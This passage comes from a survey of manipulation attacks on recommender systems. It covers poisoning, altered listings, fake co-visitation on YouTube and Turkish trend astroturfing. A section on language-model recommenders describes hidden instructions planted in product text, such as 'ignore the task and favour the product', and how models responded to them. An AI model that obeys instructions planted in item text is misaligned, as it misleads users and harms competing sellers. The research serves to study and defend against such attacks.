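The researchers also placed the altered item among every user's candidates. A platform may do this to give new items a start, but otherwise the item would first have to get through retrieval. Shops could also stop sellers from replacing a picture once an item starts collecting interactions, as Liu and Larson suggest, though this doesn't help with a picture altered before the first upload. The expert attack still raised exposure from 0.13% to 1.85% on Amazon against a version of VBPR trained to resist small disturbances.

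### Rewritten text and hidden instructions

Recommenders built on language models read titles, descriptions and sometimes reviews, so an attacker can influence them through that text. *Trustworthy Recommendation in the Era of Large Language Models* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes textual attacks as subtle changes to an item's description that promote or demote it. Prompt injection is a blunter method, in which the attacker puts an instruction to the model in the text, such as "list this product first".

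Paeng (2026), in *The Injection Paradox*, compared the two methods in one experiment. Paeng gave language models 40 documents about wireless earbuds from nine brands and had them recommend products. Four documents were about Edifier, and Paeng altered one. One version added persuasive wording that looks normal to a person, such as emotional praise and a claim to be number one. Another added only a hidden instruction, which made the document about 10% longer. The last version combined both and was about three times as long as the original. The table gives the share of trials, 50 or 100 per entry, in which the target Edifier product was among the model's top two recommendations.

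| Model | Original | Persuasive wording | Hidden instruction | Both, in a longer document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 17% | 24% | 40% | 67% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 14% | 37% | 12% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26% | 70% | 8% | 2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 54% | 66% | 8% | 0% |

The instruction helped the product with GPT-4o-mini, and the effect was in the same direction with three newer GPT models. It hurt the product with the two larger Claude models. Paeng attributes this to safety training that treats such instructions as a violation, although the experiment can't separate this from other differences between the models. Persuasive wording raised the figure with every model, though the rise for GPT-4o-mini was small enough to be due to chance.

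Paeng also argues that the instruction harms the whole brand, including the three documents that nobody altered. When a review of another brand replaced the fourth document, Opus still recommended the product in 28% of trials, compared with 8% when the document contained the instruction. The evidence from Sonnet is weaker, because it recommended the product in 8% of trials in both cases, so the instruction alone did no more damage than removing the document. If the effect on Opus is general, a competitor could make a rival's product less likely to be recommended by planting instructions in a text about it, but Paeng did not test this on a live service.

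All 40 documents went straight to the model, whereas a shop would first have to select documents from a large catalogue. In *Can It Reach the Generator?*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) show how much this selection matters. Their system searched Amazon product listings, passed the ten best matches to a language model for reordering, and gave the top five to the same model, which recommended three. They tried seven published attacks, each on 800 targets that originally ranked sixth or tenth after reordering.

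Inserting text into a listing changes how well it matches a search. For targets that had ranked tenth, about a fifth of the altered listings dropped out before the language model read them. Listings with a fixed instruction to ignore the task and favour the product remained only 59% of the time, compared with 88% to 95% for those with text that a language model had written and refined. The reordering step often helped the attacker because it also used a language model, which could follow the inserted instruction. Over the whole process, attacks that optimised strings of tokens mathematically succeeded less than 2% of the time. Only the attacks written by language models stayed effective, though earlier tests had overstated their effectiveness.

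No ready-made filter caught every kind of attack. But a filter that Yin and colleagues trained on a small set of examples had an F1 score of 97.3%, which combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that were correct. Explicit instructions may therefore be fairly easy to filter out once a platform has examples of them. Persuasive wording is harder to ban, because honest sellers use it too.

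### The case that collection carries the greater risk

The argument that the collection stage carries more risk than the serving stage rests on four premises: poisoning needs only an ordinary user's access, one injection reaches many users, the effect stays in the model's parameters after the attacker leaves, and the effect is hard to trace to its source. How convincing each premise is depends on which serving attack poisoning is compared with.

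#### Access

Profile pollution requires more than a customer's account. The attacker must find a weakness in how a service accepts requests and then get the victim to open a page. The insider's image attack requires data that ordinary sellers don't have.

Sellers on an open marketplace write their own titles and upload their own pictures, and becoming a seller may be as easy as becoming a customer. On a video app, ordinary users upload the videos. Even someone with nothing to sell may be able to supply text that the model reads. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes a shopping assistant that uses a language model to summarise customer reviews, and points out that a reviewer could include instructions to boost one product or discredit another.

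The premise therefore holds for a film service that chooses its own catalogue and doesn't feed users' text to the model. It fails for a marketplace, where altering an item may even take less effort than poisoning the training data. Liu and Larson's seller needs one listing, while most of the poisoning attacks described earlier used dozens or hundreds of fake accounts. However, fake accounts can target any item in the shop by clicking on it, whereas a seller can rewrite only their own listings. Reviews offer a similarly wide choice of targets if the model reads them.

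#### Reach

False interactions in the training data can affect everyone who uses the model, while a forged history affects only one account. An attacker who wants to influence 10,000 people this second way needs all of them to open a page containing the exploit, though hiding it on one popular website might achieve this.

An altered item also reaches every user for whom the model scores it. In the VBPR experiment on Amazon, altering one picture gained an item about 456 extra users on average. In the largest poisoning experiment described earlier, 526 fake accounts gained a set of target books 13 extra readers. The comparison favours the picture attack, because Liu and Larson put the new item among every user's candidates, while the books had to compete with the whole catalogue. Still, it shows that the effects of attacks on the serving stage aren't always small.

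Poisoning has one advantage over altering a listing. If a platform's retrieval and ranking models share one interaction log, the same false clicks can help train all of them. An altered listing has to do well at every step, and many of the attacks tested by Yin and colleagues failed to do so. An attacker can write a listing that suits each step, as the better attacks did, but this takes more care than fooling a single model.

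#### Persistence

Attacks on training and attacks on serving can both keep working without further effort from the attacker, so persistence in that sense doesn't make either one a greater risk. A model keeps what it learned from fake accounts after their owner abandons them. An altered picture also stays in place without further work by the seller, and the long-term attack on Google's search history outlasted dozens of later searches. Fresh data may gradually dilute the poison in a model, as the previous section explained, but new clicks on other items don't make an altered picture less effective.

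Poisoned training data can keep affecting recommendations after the platform discovers the attack. If a shop finds an altered product picture, it can restore the original, and the next request will use it. If it finds and deletes 500 fake accounts, the model's parameters stay the same, and the recommendations don't improve until the shop retrains the model or goes back to an earlier version. The effects of an altered picture can also persist, because genuine users may have clicked on the item while the picture was up, and the model may already have learned from those clicks.

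#### Tracing the cause

When a serving attack causes an odd recommendation, the cause is among the inputs to the request that produced it. An engineer can rerun the request with the original picture, or without the last ten actions in the history, and see whether the item drops in the ranking. Each test takes a fraction of a second. If the cause is in the training data, it is somewhere among perhaps billions of examples, and the direct way to test a group of suspicious accounts is to train another model without their data.

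Poisoning can also be hard to notice. The trigger attack by Zhang and colleagues, for example, barely affected the accuracy of other recommendations. But serving attacks can be just as hard to notice. In Paeng's experiment, the Claude models never refused to answer and recommended other brands in place of the product. A photo of shoes beside a pair of jeans looks like ordinary marketing, and Liu and Larson expect a filter for such pictures to be difficult to build. Profile pollution has the added problem that the log records the attacker's actions as the victim's.

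Once an attack has been noticed, its cause is still easier to find at the serving stage if the platform has kept the inputs, but it may not have. In 2013, Amazon stored the relevant browsing history in the user's own browser, and a seller can replace an altered picture before anyone investigates. Language models make this harder because their answers vary. Opus left the Edifier product out of its top two in 46% of trials even without an attack, so a single rerun would prove very little.

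### How the stages compare

The argument for putting data collection first holds against profile pollution, which has the narrowest reach and is the easiest to repair. It is much weaker against altered items, because a marketplace seller can alter a listing as easily as a customer can click, and the altered listing may reach as many people as poisoning does. Poisoning is still harder to trace and slower to undo, which is a good reason to check interactions before training on them. But whether it does more harm overall also depends on how often people attempt each attack and how often they succeed.

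The table treats hidden instructions separately from other altered content because reviewers and other third parties may be able to plant them.

| | False interactions in training data | Polluted user history | Altered image or text | Hidden instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Ordinary accounts, usually many | A way to act as the victim | Control of a listing or upload | Control of any text the model reads |
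| Delay | Until the next model update, from minutes to a day or more | Until the service reads the changed history | Until the platform processes the new content | Until the system can retrieve the new text |
| Reach | People whose scores depend on the changed parameters | The victim's account | People for whom the item is a candidate | People whose request brings up the text |
| Persistence | Until later data outweigh it or the platform restores the model | On Google in 2013, from ten minutes to dozens of searches | As long as the content stays up and the model responds to it | As long as the text stays up and the model responds to it |
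| Traceability | Low, as a direct test requires retraining | High if the platform keeps the history | High if the platform keeps old versions | Fairly high, but needs repeated runs |
| Repair | Remove the data, then retrain or go back to an earlier model | Delete the false actions and block forged requests | Restore the original content | Delete or filter the text |

### Attacks that cross the boundary

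Profile pollution changes a model's input and poisoning changes its parameters, but one false action can do both. The advertising model described by Ploshkin and colleagues reads a user's latest events at each request. If the platform also trains on those events, a forged click first changes the victim's own recommendations and later helps to change other people's. Profile pollution can then poison the model through real, established accounts, so the attacker doesn't have to create any, and checks on new accounts wouldn't stop the attack.

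Engineers could separate the two effects by computing recommendations four times, using the parameters from before and after the attack, each with and without the false actions. The next table gives two invented examples of the share of users who would see the target.

| Parameters | User histories | Independent effects | Trigger attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | Without false actions | 1% | 1% |
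| Before the attack | With false actions | 6% | 1% |
| After the attack | Without false actions | 4% | 1% |
| After the attack | With false actions | 9% | 40% |

In the first example, the changed histories add five percentage points and the changed parameters add three, and neither effect depends on the other. In the second, neither change has any effect alone. Zhang and colleagues produced a similar pattern by training a model to recommend the target item after a trigger item. They waited for users to interact with the trigger themselves, but an attacker who could also pollute histories might insert it into them. Deleting the trigger from a victim's history would then appear to solve the problem, but the model would still respond to the trigger when the next person clicked on it.

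On a real system, the comparison would be rough, because an older copy of the model also lacks what the current one has since learned from genuine users. Some of the difference between them would not come from the attack.

Xing and colleagues combined the two stages on YouTube. They uploaded two three-minute videos and asked volunteers to watch one after the other, which gave the videos 65 and 68 views. YouTube then treated the videos as related. When the researchers forged a view of one video on a new account, YouTube recommended the other, placing it first beside 80 of the 114 test videos. The volunteers' views changed data that YouTube used for everybody, while the forged request changed only one account's viewing history.

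A platform such as YouTube can update its counts of which videos people watch together without training any model. A false count still reaches many users and remains after the people who produced it have left. When assessing risk, it therefore makes more sense to group shared counts with model parameters than with one user's history.

#### Online training

When a platform updates its model frequently, attacks on serving and attacks on training differ less in how soon they take effect. A forged history affects the victim's next request, and in a system like Kuaishou's, false interactions can affect other users about half an hour later. An attacker who can see results that quickly can also adjust more often. The two kinds of attack still differ in whom they affect and how they can be repaired. If a platform deletes a false action from one person's history, that person's next request no longer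 uses it, but any changes the action has already made to shared parameters remain.

Where the computation happens also doesn't reliably show whether an attack is data poisoning. An attack on the small corrections that Yu and colleagues proposed would take place on serving hardware, but it would still be data poisoning because the false interactions would change parameters used for later requests.

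#### Item text used twice

Researchers classify the same kind of text edit differently depending on whether the model retrains on it. *PACT* (2026) studies promotional rewriting of news headlines, which is a serving attack because the recommender stays fixed and only the headline changes. *Stealthy LLM-Driven Data Poisoning Attacks Against Embedding-Based Retrieval-Augmented Recommender Systems* (2025) calls rewritten descriptions data poisoning because it measures their effect after the system retrains on them. In that study, a language model changes up to 10% of a film's description, for instance by adding "exhilarating" to promote the film or "lackluster" to demote it.

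A recommender may use item text both during training, when it learns which words go with items that people like, and at each request, when it reads the current words again. *Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems* (2026) tested rewritten titles on models trained on those titles, with and without randomly generated false interactions. Adding the false interactions made most of the attacks more effective. A platform that checks only its interaction log or only its item text would miss part of a combined attack.

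If a seller restores the original title after such an attack, the recommender uses it for the next request. But the model may still have learned from the false title, from fake clicks and from real clicks that the false title attracted. The platform would have to deal with those effects separately, even though the listing now looks normal.

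## What has been observed on live platforms

Most of the experiments described so far used simulations or public datasets. Evidence from live platforms is harder to interpret, because a report of fake activity may support any of four claims, and each requires different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Fake engagement exists on the platform | A record of the purchase, or accounts traced to one operator |
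| It changed a visible count | The count before and after, once the platform has had time to remove false activity |
| It changed what the platform recommended | Recommendations with and without the fake engagement, for comparable items and viewers |
| It did so by changing a trained model | Two versions of the model, trained with and without the fake engagement and given the same inputs |

The NATO centre's purchases show that bought likes can stay on a post for weeks, but they don't show that the likes affect recommendations. False activity can also affect recommendations without changing a visible count, since a recommender may learn from viewing time, which other users can't see.

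People may also fake engagement for reasons unrelated to recommendations. If a music service pays a royalty for every play, a fraudster has a reason to fake plays even if nobody's recommendations change. Those plays may still enter the interaction log and distort recommendations, but proof of royalty fraud doesn't establish that this happened.

### False joint views on five services

The strongest public evidence that outsiders can change recommendations on a live service comes from researchers who created false interactions themselves. Yang, Gong and Cai (2017), in *Fake Co-visitation Injection Attacks to Recommender Systems*, attacked lists such as "People who viewed this also viewed" on YouTube, eBay, Amazon, Yelp and LinkedIn.

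These lists appear beside an item and depend largely on joint views, meaning how often people open two items in the same browser session. In the formula that YouTube had published, the similarity between a video $a$, which the researchers call the anchor, and a target $t$ is

$$s_{at} = \frac{w_{at}}{w_a\, w_t},$$

where $w_{at}$ is the number of joint views and $w_a$ and $w_t$ are the total views of each video. Suppose an attacker opens the anchor and the target together $m$ times. The anchor's own popularity affects every score on its list equally, so it cancels out. The target overtakes a video $k$ on that list if

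$$\frac{w_{at}+m}{w_t+m} > \frac{w_{ak}}{w_k}.$$

To beat the rival, the target needs a higher share of its views to be joint views with the anchor. If the rival has 2,000 views, 100 of them joint, its share is 5%. A target with no joint views would then need six false ones if it has 100 views, but 106 if it has 2,000. YouTube limited the advantage of having few views by excluding videos with very few.

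Yang, Gong and Cai ran the attack from one server. Their program opened pages in pairs at random intervals, and a VPN service costing about $10 a month made the visits appear to come from all over the world. On each site, they chose 20 items to promote and 20 to demote. They spent about a week estimating data the site did not publish and then attacked for three weeks. On YouTube, the program let each video play for about three minutes and produced about 2,400 joint views every 12 hours.

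Each promoted video appeared on the lists of more than 200 anchors on average, and the attack worked on more than half of the anchors tried. The anchors for one target had over 600,000 views in total, but these were past views, so the figure doesn't measure how many people later saw the target. The researchers chose anchors with between 500 and 10,000 views each because more popular videos took more false views to attack.

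In a second YouTube test, on personal recommendations, the researchers registered 25 accounts, used each to watch up to 100 random videos, and tried to get a target video onto the first page of each account's recommendations. The more false joint views they injected, the more of these accounts were shown the target. They didn't have to alter the accounts' histories, so the effect must have come through data that YouTube shared between users.

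Results on the other sites were smaller. eBay gave much more weight to registered users than to anonymous visitors, so the researchers created ten accounts by hand. A smaller share of their attempts succeeded there than on YouTube. On Yelp, a promoted restaurant reached the lists of more than 20 others on average, although each list had only three slots. On LinkedIn, where the recommended items were people, the researchers used five real accounts to get a target onto about 15 more lists. They excluded from their results the lists that Amazon replaced during the test. They did not try to influence lists based on purchases, because buying the products would have cost too much.

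The researchers report no comparison with items they had not tried to manipulate. An item might have appeared on a list by chance, since they chose anchors with similar keywords or from the same category. Chance is unlikely to explain 200 lists, but it is a bigger problem for the demotion tests, where an item only had to disappear from a list to count as a success.

The researchers acknowledged that they couldn't do the experiment without affecting real services. They kept it small, reported the attacks to the companies, and confirmed that the research was exempt from ethics board review. Their discussion of risk covers the services and the people who saw the recommendations, but not the sellers and restaurants whose items they tried to demote. A later test could avoid the risk to them by using only the researchers' own items.

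This experiment is good evidence that false interactions changed recommendations, but not that they changed a trained model, because a platform can count how often items are viewed together without training a model. Yang, Gong and Cai say it is unclear whether the attack would work on the deep recommender that Google had recently described for YouTube. Their results are also almost ten years old.

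### Copying a recommender from its public lists

In *Reverse Attack*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2021) wanted to design an attack without knowing a service's algorithm or data. They collected recommendations from Airbnb, Amazon, the Chinese service NetEase Music and the film site MovieLens, then trained a surrogate model to predict which items each service treated as related.

For Airbnb listings in Manhattan, 97% of the surrogate's five closest matches were also among Airbnb's own. For products from across Amazon, the figure was 75% for the closest five and 50% for the closest 20. The researchers had collected only 50,000 of Amazon's more than 350 million products. They also drew the test items from the collected data, so the surrogate may have partly memorised the lists instead of learning to predict them.

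For ethical reasons, the researchers injected fake users only into datasets on their own computer and did not attack any of the four services. The study therefore supports none of the four claims about a live platform, but it does suggest that public recommendation lists can give an attacker useful information about a model.

The researchers limited themselves to four requests a minute, followed the sites' rules for automated visitors and replaced item names with coded strings. But MovieLens bases its recommendations on a user's ratings, so the researchers repeatedly rated films to see what it would recommend. If MovieLens trained on those ratings, the study added some false data to a live service, though probably too little to matter.

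They also checked 21,967 product subcategories on Amazon and eBay to see whether real shops have niches small enough to attack with few fake users. About 77% of the Amazon subcategories and 42% of the eBay ones had fewer than 10,000 items. In an offline test on blues music, a subcategory with 3,205 items and 6,772 users, 100 fake users got the target items into about 43% of the top-ten places. Items in the dataset this subcategory came from averaged only about three ratings each. This fits the earlier finding that obscure items are easiest to move, though the usual limits of offline tests apply.

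### Fake trends on Twitter

Twitter's trend list showed topics that many people had suddenly started posting about. It used the activity of anyone with an account to decide what others saw, though it was not a deep recommender. *Ephemeral Astroturfing Attacks* (Elmas, Overdorf and colleagues, 2019) found that attackers in Turkey had been exploiting the list for years by posting about a topic and then deleting the posts.

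An attacker who controlled many accounts had each one post a chosen keyword at about the same time. The rest of each post was random Turkish words, such as "to organize milk frost deposit panel", which got past Twitter's spam filters. The accounts usually deleted the posts within ten minutes. Twitter refreshed the trend list every five minutes but did not check whether the posts it counted still existed, so a keyword could start trending after all the posts containing it had been deleted.

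Because the attackers deleted their posts, users couldn't report the posts as spam, and anyone who clicked on the trend found an empty page that the attacker's client could fill with new posts. Deletion also let the attackers use stolen accounts without the owners noticing. To observe this, the researchers signed up their own account for a free-follower scheme that collected people's login details. Over six months, the scheme posted from the account 563 times and deleted the posts soon afterwards.

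Elmas and colleagues then searched a public archive containing 1% of all tweets. They counted a trend as attacked if the sample included at least four deleted random-word posts about it and more than 45% of all such posts about it had been deleted. On trends they had labelled by hand and kept out of training, this rule produced no false alarms and found 98.9% of the attacks. Between June 2015 and September 2019, it identified 32,895 attacked trends and 108,682 accounts. By July 2020, about 45% of those accounts were no longer on Twitter.

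The researchers also recorded the trend lists every five minutes during the summer of 2019. On an average day, attacked keywords made up 26.7% of Turkey's top ten trends and 47.5% of its top five. They also accounted for 19.7% of the top ten worldwide.

The timing is good evidence that the attacks caused the trends. In about 71% of cases, the attackers had deleted every post in the sample before the keyword reached the list. Attacked keywords typically began trending about five minutes after the posts, compared with a median of 63 minutes for other trends. For at least 90.6% of attacked keywords, deleted posts made up half or more of the discussion before the keyword trended, so there was little genuine activity that could have put it on the list.

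Elmas and colleagues estimate that about 95% of attacks succeeded, but this is probably too high. Their rule for detecting an attack requires four posts in a 1% sample, which corresponds to about 400 posts on the platform, so it would miss small attacks, which are the most likely to fail.

Each hashtag's effect depended on how people reacted to it. Only the attackers' accounts used a hashtag advertising a café. One supporting a candidate in Istanbul's 2019 election spread further after popular users adopted it, and one calling for Syrians to leave the country caused a public controversy. The last two are real cases of the amplification described earlier.

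The researchers notified Twitter in July 2019 and June 2020. Twitter acknowledged the attacks, but they were still going on in February 2021. *Analyzing Activity and Suspension Patterns of Twitter Bots Attacking Turkish Twitter Trends* (2023) describes the same method. Posts usually appeared within a minute of each other, and the same accounts took part in several attacks.

If we count the trend list as recommendation, this is strong evidence that fake engagement changed what a platform recommended. It does not show that anyone changed a trained model. The same mistake could occur in a training pipeline that stores a like but ignores the user later withdrawing it.

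### Sellers who tie their goods to popular items

Researchers working with e-commerce companies can see data that outsiders can't. *Large-scale fake click detection for e-commerce recommendation systems* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2021) describes a fraud called "Ride Item's Coattails", in which fake clicks link a low-quality product to popular ones so that the recommender will show it to people interested in them. The method resembles the similarity example and the trigger attacks discussed earlier, but Li and colleagues studied it in real shopping data.

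Yu, Wang and colleagues (2023), some of whom worked at Alibaba, describe a common fraud on Taobao, Alibaba's Chinese marketplace, in *Group-based Fraud Detection Network on e-Commerce Platforms*. Groups of paid workers click on both a target product and several popular ones. Working in a group saves effort, but it also creates unusually dense connections between the same accounts and products, which a detector can look for.

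Other frauds on such marketplaces have different aims. Yu and colleagues describe groups that post fake ratings for a target and also rate normal products to look like ordinary customers. *Online E-Commerce Fraud* reports that some merchants use fake visits and purchases to raise their products in search results. Search rankings may depend on a different model from the recommender.

These papers are good evidence that sellers have tried to manipulate a live recommender through coattail fraud, but much weaker evidence that the sellers succeeded. Both studies of this fraud test how well a detector finds the false clicks, which doesn't require knowing whether the clicks changed anybody's recommendations. The fraud is common, which suggests that sellers think it works, and a seller can check whether a product has appeared beside a popular one. But some sellers may be paying for a service that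 does nothing, or mistaking an ordinary rise in sales for its effect.

### Reports from 2026

Recent news reports give a sense of how much fake activity there is but contain less about recommendations. Political Wire's *Russian Bots Manipulate View Counts On Fake Videos* (2026) quotes a Bloomberg investigation published on 16 October, less than three weeks before the US midterm elections. According to Bloomberg, Russian operators used bots to inflate the view counts of invented posts about celebrities and Democratic candidates. The posts included AI-generated videos of well-known actors and musicians attacking Democrats, which began appearing on X in early September.

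This account supports the claim that false activity changed a visible count, but it doesn't show that X recommended the videos to more people as a result. The inflated counts may still have attracted real viewers, whose activity could have influenced the recommender later.

TikTok's own figures show only that fake accounts exist. *Миллион забаненных ботов в день, а толку ноль* (Antipov, 2026), an article on a Russian security news site, reports that TikTok removed more than 86 million fake accounts in the first three months of 2026, or about 960,000 a day. Antipov points out that this is not a count of bots, since people run some of the accounts by hand. The figure also doesn't measure fake likes or views, because one removed account might have liked thousands of videos and another none.

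The total is also a poor guide to how many fake accounts TikTok misses. The 86 million it removed could be nearly all of them or only a small share. Many of those removed may also be simple spam accounts, which automated systems find fairly quickly.

A small network of accounts can matter more than a large one. Antipov cites a case from TikTok's reports in which six profiles run from Kazakhstan had almost 493,000 followers between them. The operators had taken over pages that were already popular and used them to criticise US foreign policy. The reports list the size and methods of such networks, but it is hard to tell from them how many people saw the posts before the accounts were removed or how long the network went unnoticed. Without that information, we can't tell whether TikTok's recommender helped spread the posts.

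### Why outsiders can rarely prove that a model changed

Outside researchers can use a randomized experiment to show that fake engagement changed recommendations. Suppose they upload 40 videos and buy likes for 20 chosen at random. They then open new accounts, and the platform recommends 12 of the 20 promoted videos to those accounts but only two of the others. Because the choice was random, differences in video quality are unlikely to explain the gap, and the purchased likes are the best explanation. By using their own videos, the researchers also avoid deliberately pushing anyone else's off a list.

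The result still wouldn't show how the likes had their effect. At least four explanations would fit:

- The recommender reads an item's number of likes as an input. The input changed, while the model's parameters stayed the same.
- The platform keeps a table of which items people view or like together, as in the YouTube attack, and the false activity changed the table.
- Real people saw the high like count and watched the videos, and the recommender responded to their activity.
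- The platform trained its model on the purchased likes, which changed the parameters.

Several of these can happen at once, and the third may also change the parameters.

The delay before recommendations change gives only a hint about whether a platform retrained a model. Yang, Gong and Cai had to wait 24 to 48 hours for the lists to change on YouTube, and similar delays were common on the other sites. A daily update of either a model or a table of joint views could explain this. On a platform that updates everything within minutes, the delay would be even less informative.

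Another approach is to withdraw the false engagement and see whether the effect remains. If the recommendations don't change back, the model may have learned from the likes before they disappeared. But the effect can also persist for other reasons. Twitter's fake trends outlasted the posts that caused them because the system ignored deletions, and real viewers' reactions could keep a video on recommendation lists.

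A negative result would be just as hard to interpret. If purchased likes had no effect, the platform might have filtered them out before training, or it might have trained on them without the model changing enough to affect anyone's recommendations. The researchers can't distinguish these cases because they don't know which interactions reached the training data.

The platform could find out by retraining the model without the suspicious interactions and comparing both versions on the same inputs, much as in the comparison in the previous section. It has the interaction log, the decisions of its fraud filters and, in some cases, saved copies of earlier models. Its engineers would have to repeat the test several times, because two models trained on identical data can differ by chance. That would be expensive for a very large recommender, so they might start with a smaller version, although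 its results might not apply fully to the large one.

Independent auditors could run the same test if a company gave them access or a regulator required it. Otherwise, outsiders must rely on what companies publish. The industrial papers on coattail fraud come from researchers with access to real marketplace data, but they measure how well detectors perform, not how much the fraud damages recommendations. Companies have little reason to publish measurements of that damage, since these could embarrass them and teach sellers which methods work.

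The lack of public proof is therefore only weak evidence that such manipulation is rare.

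## Where manipulation ends and ordinary participation begins

To keep manipulation out of its training data, a platform has to define it precisely enough for a filter to apply. Fake profiles run by a single seller clearly count as manipulation. But many real people also click to influence the recommender, using their own accounts and without being paid, and a filter based on too broad a definition would discard their activity too.

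A definition of manipulation could require a false identity, payment, automation, coordination with other people, or an intention to change what the recommender does. The table applies each criterion to five hard cases and two ordinary frauds. "Yes" means a filter using only that criterion would treat the case as manipulation. Each fan and each blocker acts by hand and has one account.

| Case | False identity | Payment | Automation | Coordination | Intention |
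|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fans agree to replay a song to lift it | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| A user clicks to train their own feed | No | No | No | No | Yes |
| A paid reviewer likes the product | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Real people agree to block an account to reduce its reach | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| A software agent browses for its owner | No | No | Yes | No | No |
| A seller runs 500 fake accounts by hand | Yes | No | No | Yes | Yes |
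| Paid workers click on a product through their own accounts | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

No column separates the two frauds from the other five cases.

### False identity, payment and automation

False identity gives the fewest false alarms in the table, but it misses paid workers who use their own accounts. It would also miss real people's stolen accounts, like those behind Turkey's fake trends, unless the platform checked who was operating them. Some honest people also have more than one account. Several users surveyed for *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation* (Cen, Ilyas and colleagues, 2024) reported keeping separate accounts for different moods.

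Payment does not reliably show whether a review is honest. A reviewer who likes the headphones they received for free can describe them accurately, and a seller can write fake reviews without paying anyone. But payment does affect what a recommender can learn. The reviewer might never have chosen the headphones from a list, so the click that led to the review is weak evidence of demand, even if the review is sincere and useful to shoppers.

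Software agents raise a similar problem. Suppose a customer asks an agent to find a cheap waterproof jacket, and it opens 200 product pages before buying one. The purchase reflects what the customer wanted, but most of the page views reflect how the agent searches. A filter that removed all automated activity would lose the purchase, and one that kept everything from a genuine customer's account would train the recommender on 199 views that reveal little about the customer's taste. Neither filter would stop a seller who runs fake accounts by hand.

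### Users who train their own feed

Treating any intention to influence the recommender as manipulation would cover far more people. Cen and colleagues built a music player and ran a randomised experiment with 750 participants. They told half the participants to expect personal recommendations at the end, and told the others only that the researchers would use their behaviour to study musical preferences. After a warm-up session, each participant read one of three descriptions of how the algorithm learned.

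Participants who read that the recommender mainly tracked likes and dislikes used those buttons 1.9 times as much as those who read that it mainly tracked listening time. The promise of recommendations also changed behaviour on almost every measure, which makes it less likely that participants were simply doing what they thought the researchers wanted. Nearly half said they also adapted their behaviour on real platforms, and some ignored songs or videos they liked to avoid getting too many similar ones.

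The researchers describe this with a simple model. A naive user responds to recommendation $Z_t$ with whatever behaviour $B_t$ gives the highest immediate benefit $U(Z_t, B_t)$. A strategic user chooses a way of behaving, $\pi$, that maximises the expected total,

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} U(Z_t, B_t)\right],$$

taking into account that today's behaviour affects tomorrow's recommendations. As an invented example, suppose that playing a silly song is worth 1 to a listener, but the listener expects this to replace five later songs worth 1 each with silly songs worth 0.5 each. Playing it gives a total of 3.5, while skipping it gives 5. The listener skips a song they would have enjoyed.

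The skip is misleading about the song but accurate about what the listener wants from the service. So defining manipulation as an action that fails to express a real preference doesn't help much, because using that definition in the filter would first require identifying which preference the action was meant to express.

*User Strategization and Trustworthy Algorithms* (Cen, Ilyas and Mądry, 2023) examines how users' strategic behaviour affects a platform. If the algorithm stays fixed and the user and the platform want similar things, this behaviour can help the platform by giving it cues it would otherwise miss. But the data then describe how people behave under that particular algorithm, so they are unreliable for designing another one. Switching to a less obvious signal, such as how long someone pauses on a post, works only until users find out about it.

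They propose designing an algorithm that gives users no reason to strategise and guarantees them some minimum benefit. They also suggest offering a choice of algorithms and better ways to give feedback. A "fewer songs like this" button, for instance, would let the listener play the silly song without being recommended five more like it. This is a sensible remedy for honest users, but it wouldn't deter an attacker, who doesn't care what the fake accounts are recommended.

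### Fans who act together

Coordination also has defenders. Researchers call it algorithmic collective action when a group of users changes the data they control to get a better result from an algorithm. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems* (Baumann and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) tested whether fans could promote a little-known artist by adding one song to their playlists.

They used a model that the streaming service Deezer had deployed to recommend songs that continue a playlist. They trained it on 980,000 public Spotify playlists and tested it on 10,000 others. Each fan controlled one playlist and could insert the new song only once, so the playlist stayed almost as it was. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner measured the effect relative to the size of the group. If the fans control a share $\alpha$ of the playlists and the model recommends the song for a share $S(\alpha)$ of the test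 playlists, the amplification is

$$\mathrm{Amp}(\alpha) = \frac{S(\alpha) - S(0)}{\alpha}.$$

Small groups did best when each fan put the new song directly after the rarest song in their playlist. The training data contain little evidence about what follows a rare song, so one playlist can supply much of it. With 0.02% of the playlists, or about 200, the average amplification was 22.8, which means the model recommended the song for about 46 of the 10,000 test playlists. When the same number of fans placed the song at random positions, they had almost no effect.

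Larger groups did better by placing the song just before songs that were popular among their own members. With 2% of the playlists, amplification was about 10, so the song reached roughly a fifth of the test playlists. A group of fans with 1% of the playlists could find rare songs using the play counts that Spotify shows publicly and still achieve over 85% of the effect it would have had with complete data.

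Baumann and Mendler-Dünner argue that such action can be effective without being hostile. The new song displaced songs at every level of popularity in the recommendations, and no particular artist lost heavily. Even when the group controlled more than 3% of the playlists, fewer than 15% of the new song's recommendations replaced a relevant one. They present such action as a way for new artists to get heard on services where, in their data, 10% of artists receive 80% of the recommendations.

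People who didn't take part have reasons to object. Listeners get a song because of a campaign they know nothing about, and each place it takes is lost to another artist. The test may also understate the harm to listeners. It counts a song as relevant only if it appears in the hidden part of the playlist, so it records no harm when the campaign displaces a song the listener would have loved but hadn't yet added. The test also involves only one campaign. If every artist's fans ran one, the artists with the most fans could gain the most, which would defeat the purpose. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner acknowledge that popular artists, or an individual with many playlists, could use the method too.

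The limit of one insertion doesn't solve this problem, because it keeps the fans' playlists pleasant to listen to without showing that the fans like the song. A record company that secretly controlled 200 playlists could make exactly the same changes, and the model would learn the same thing. The two cases differ in whether 200 people each decided to support the song or one company decided for all of them, and the playlists don't show which happened.

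### Coordinated blocking on Twitter

The same question arose in 2023 over actions meant to reduce someone's reach. On 1 April, just after Twitter published part of its recommendation code, an Argentine developer complained that the code let groups damage an account's reputation "without recourse", according to CyberScoop's *Twitter's recommendation algorithm opens platform to manipulation, bot attacks, researcher finds*. Two days later, MITRE (2023), the non-profit that maintains a standard public list of software flaws, added the problem to the list as CVE-2023-29218.

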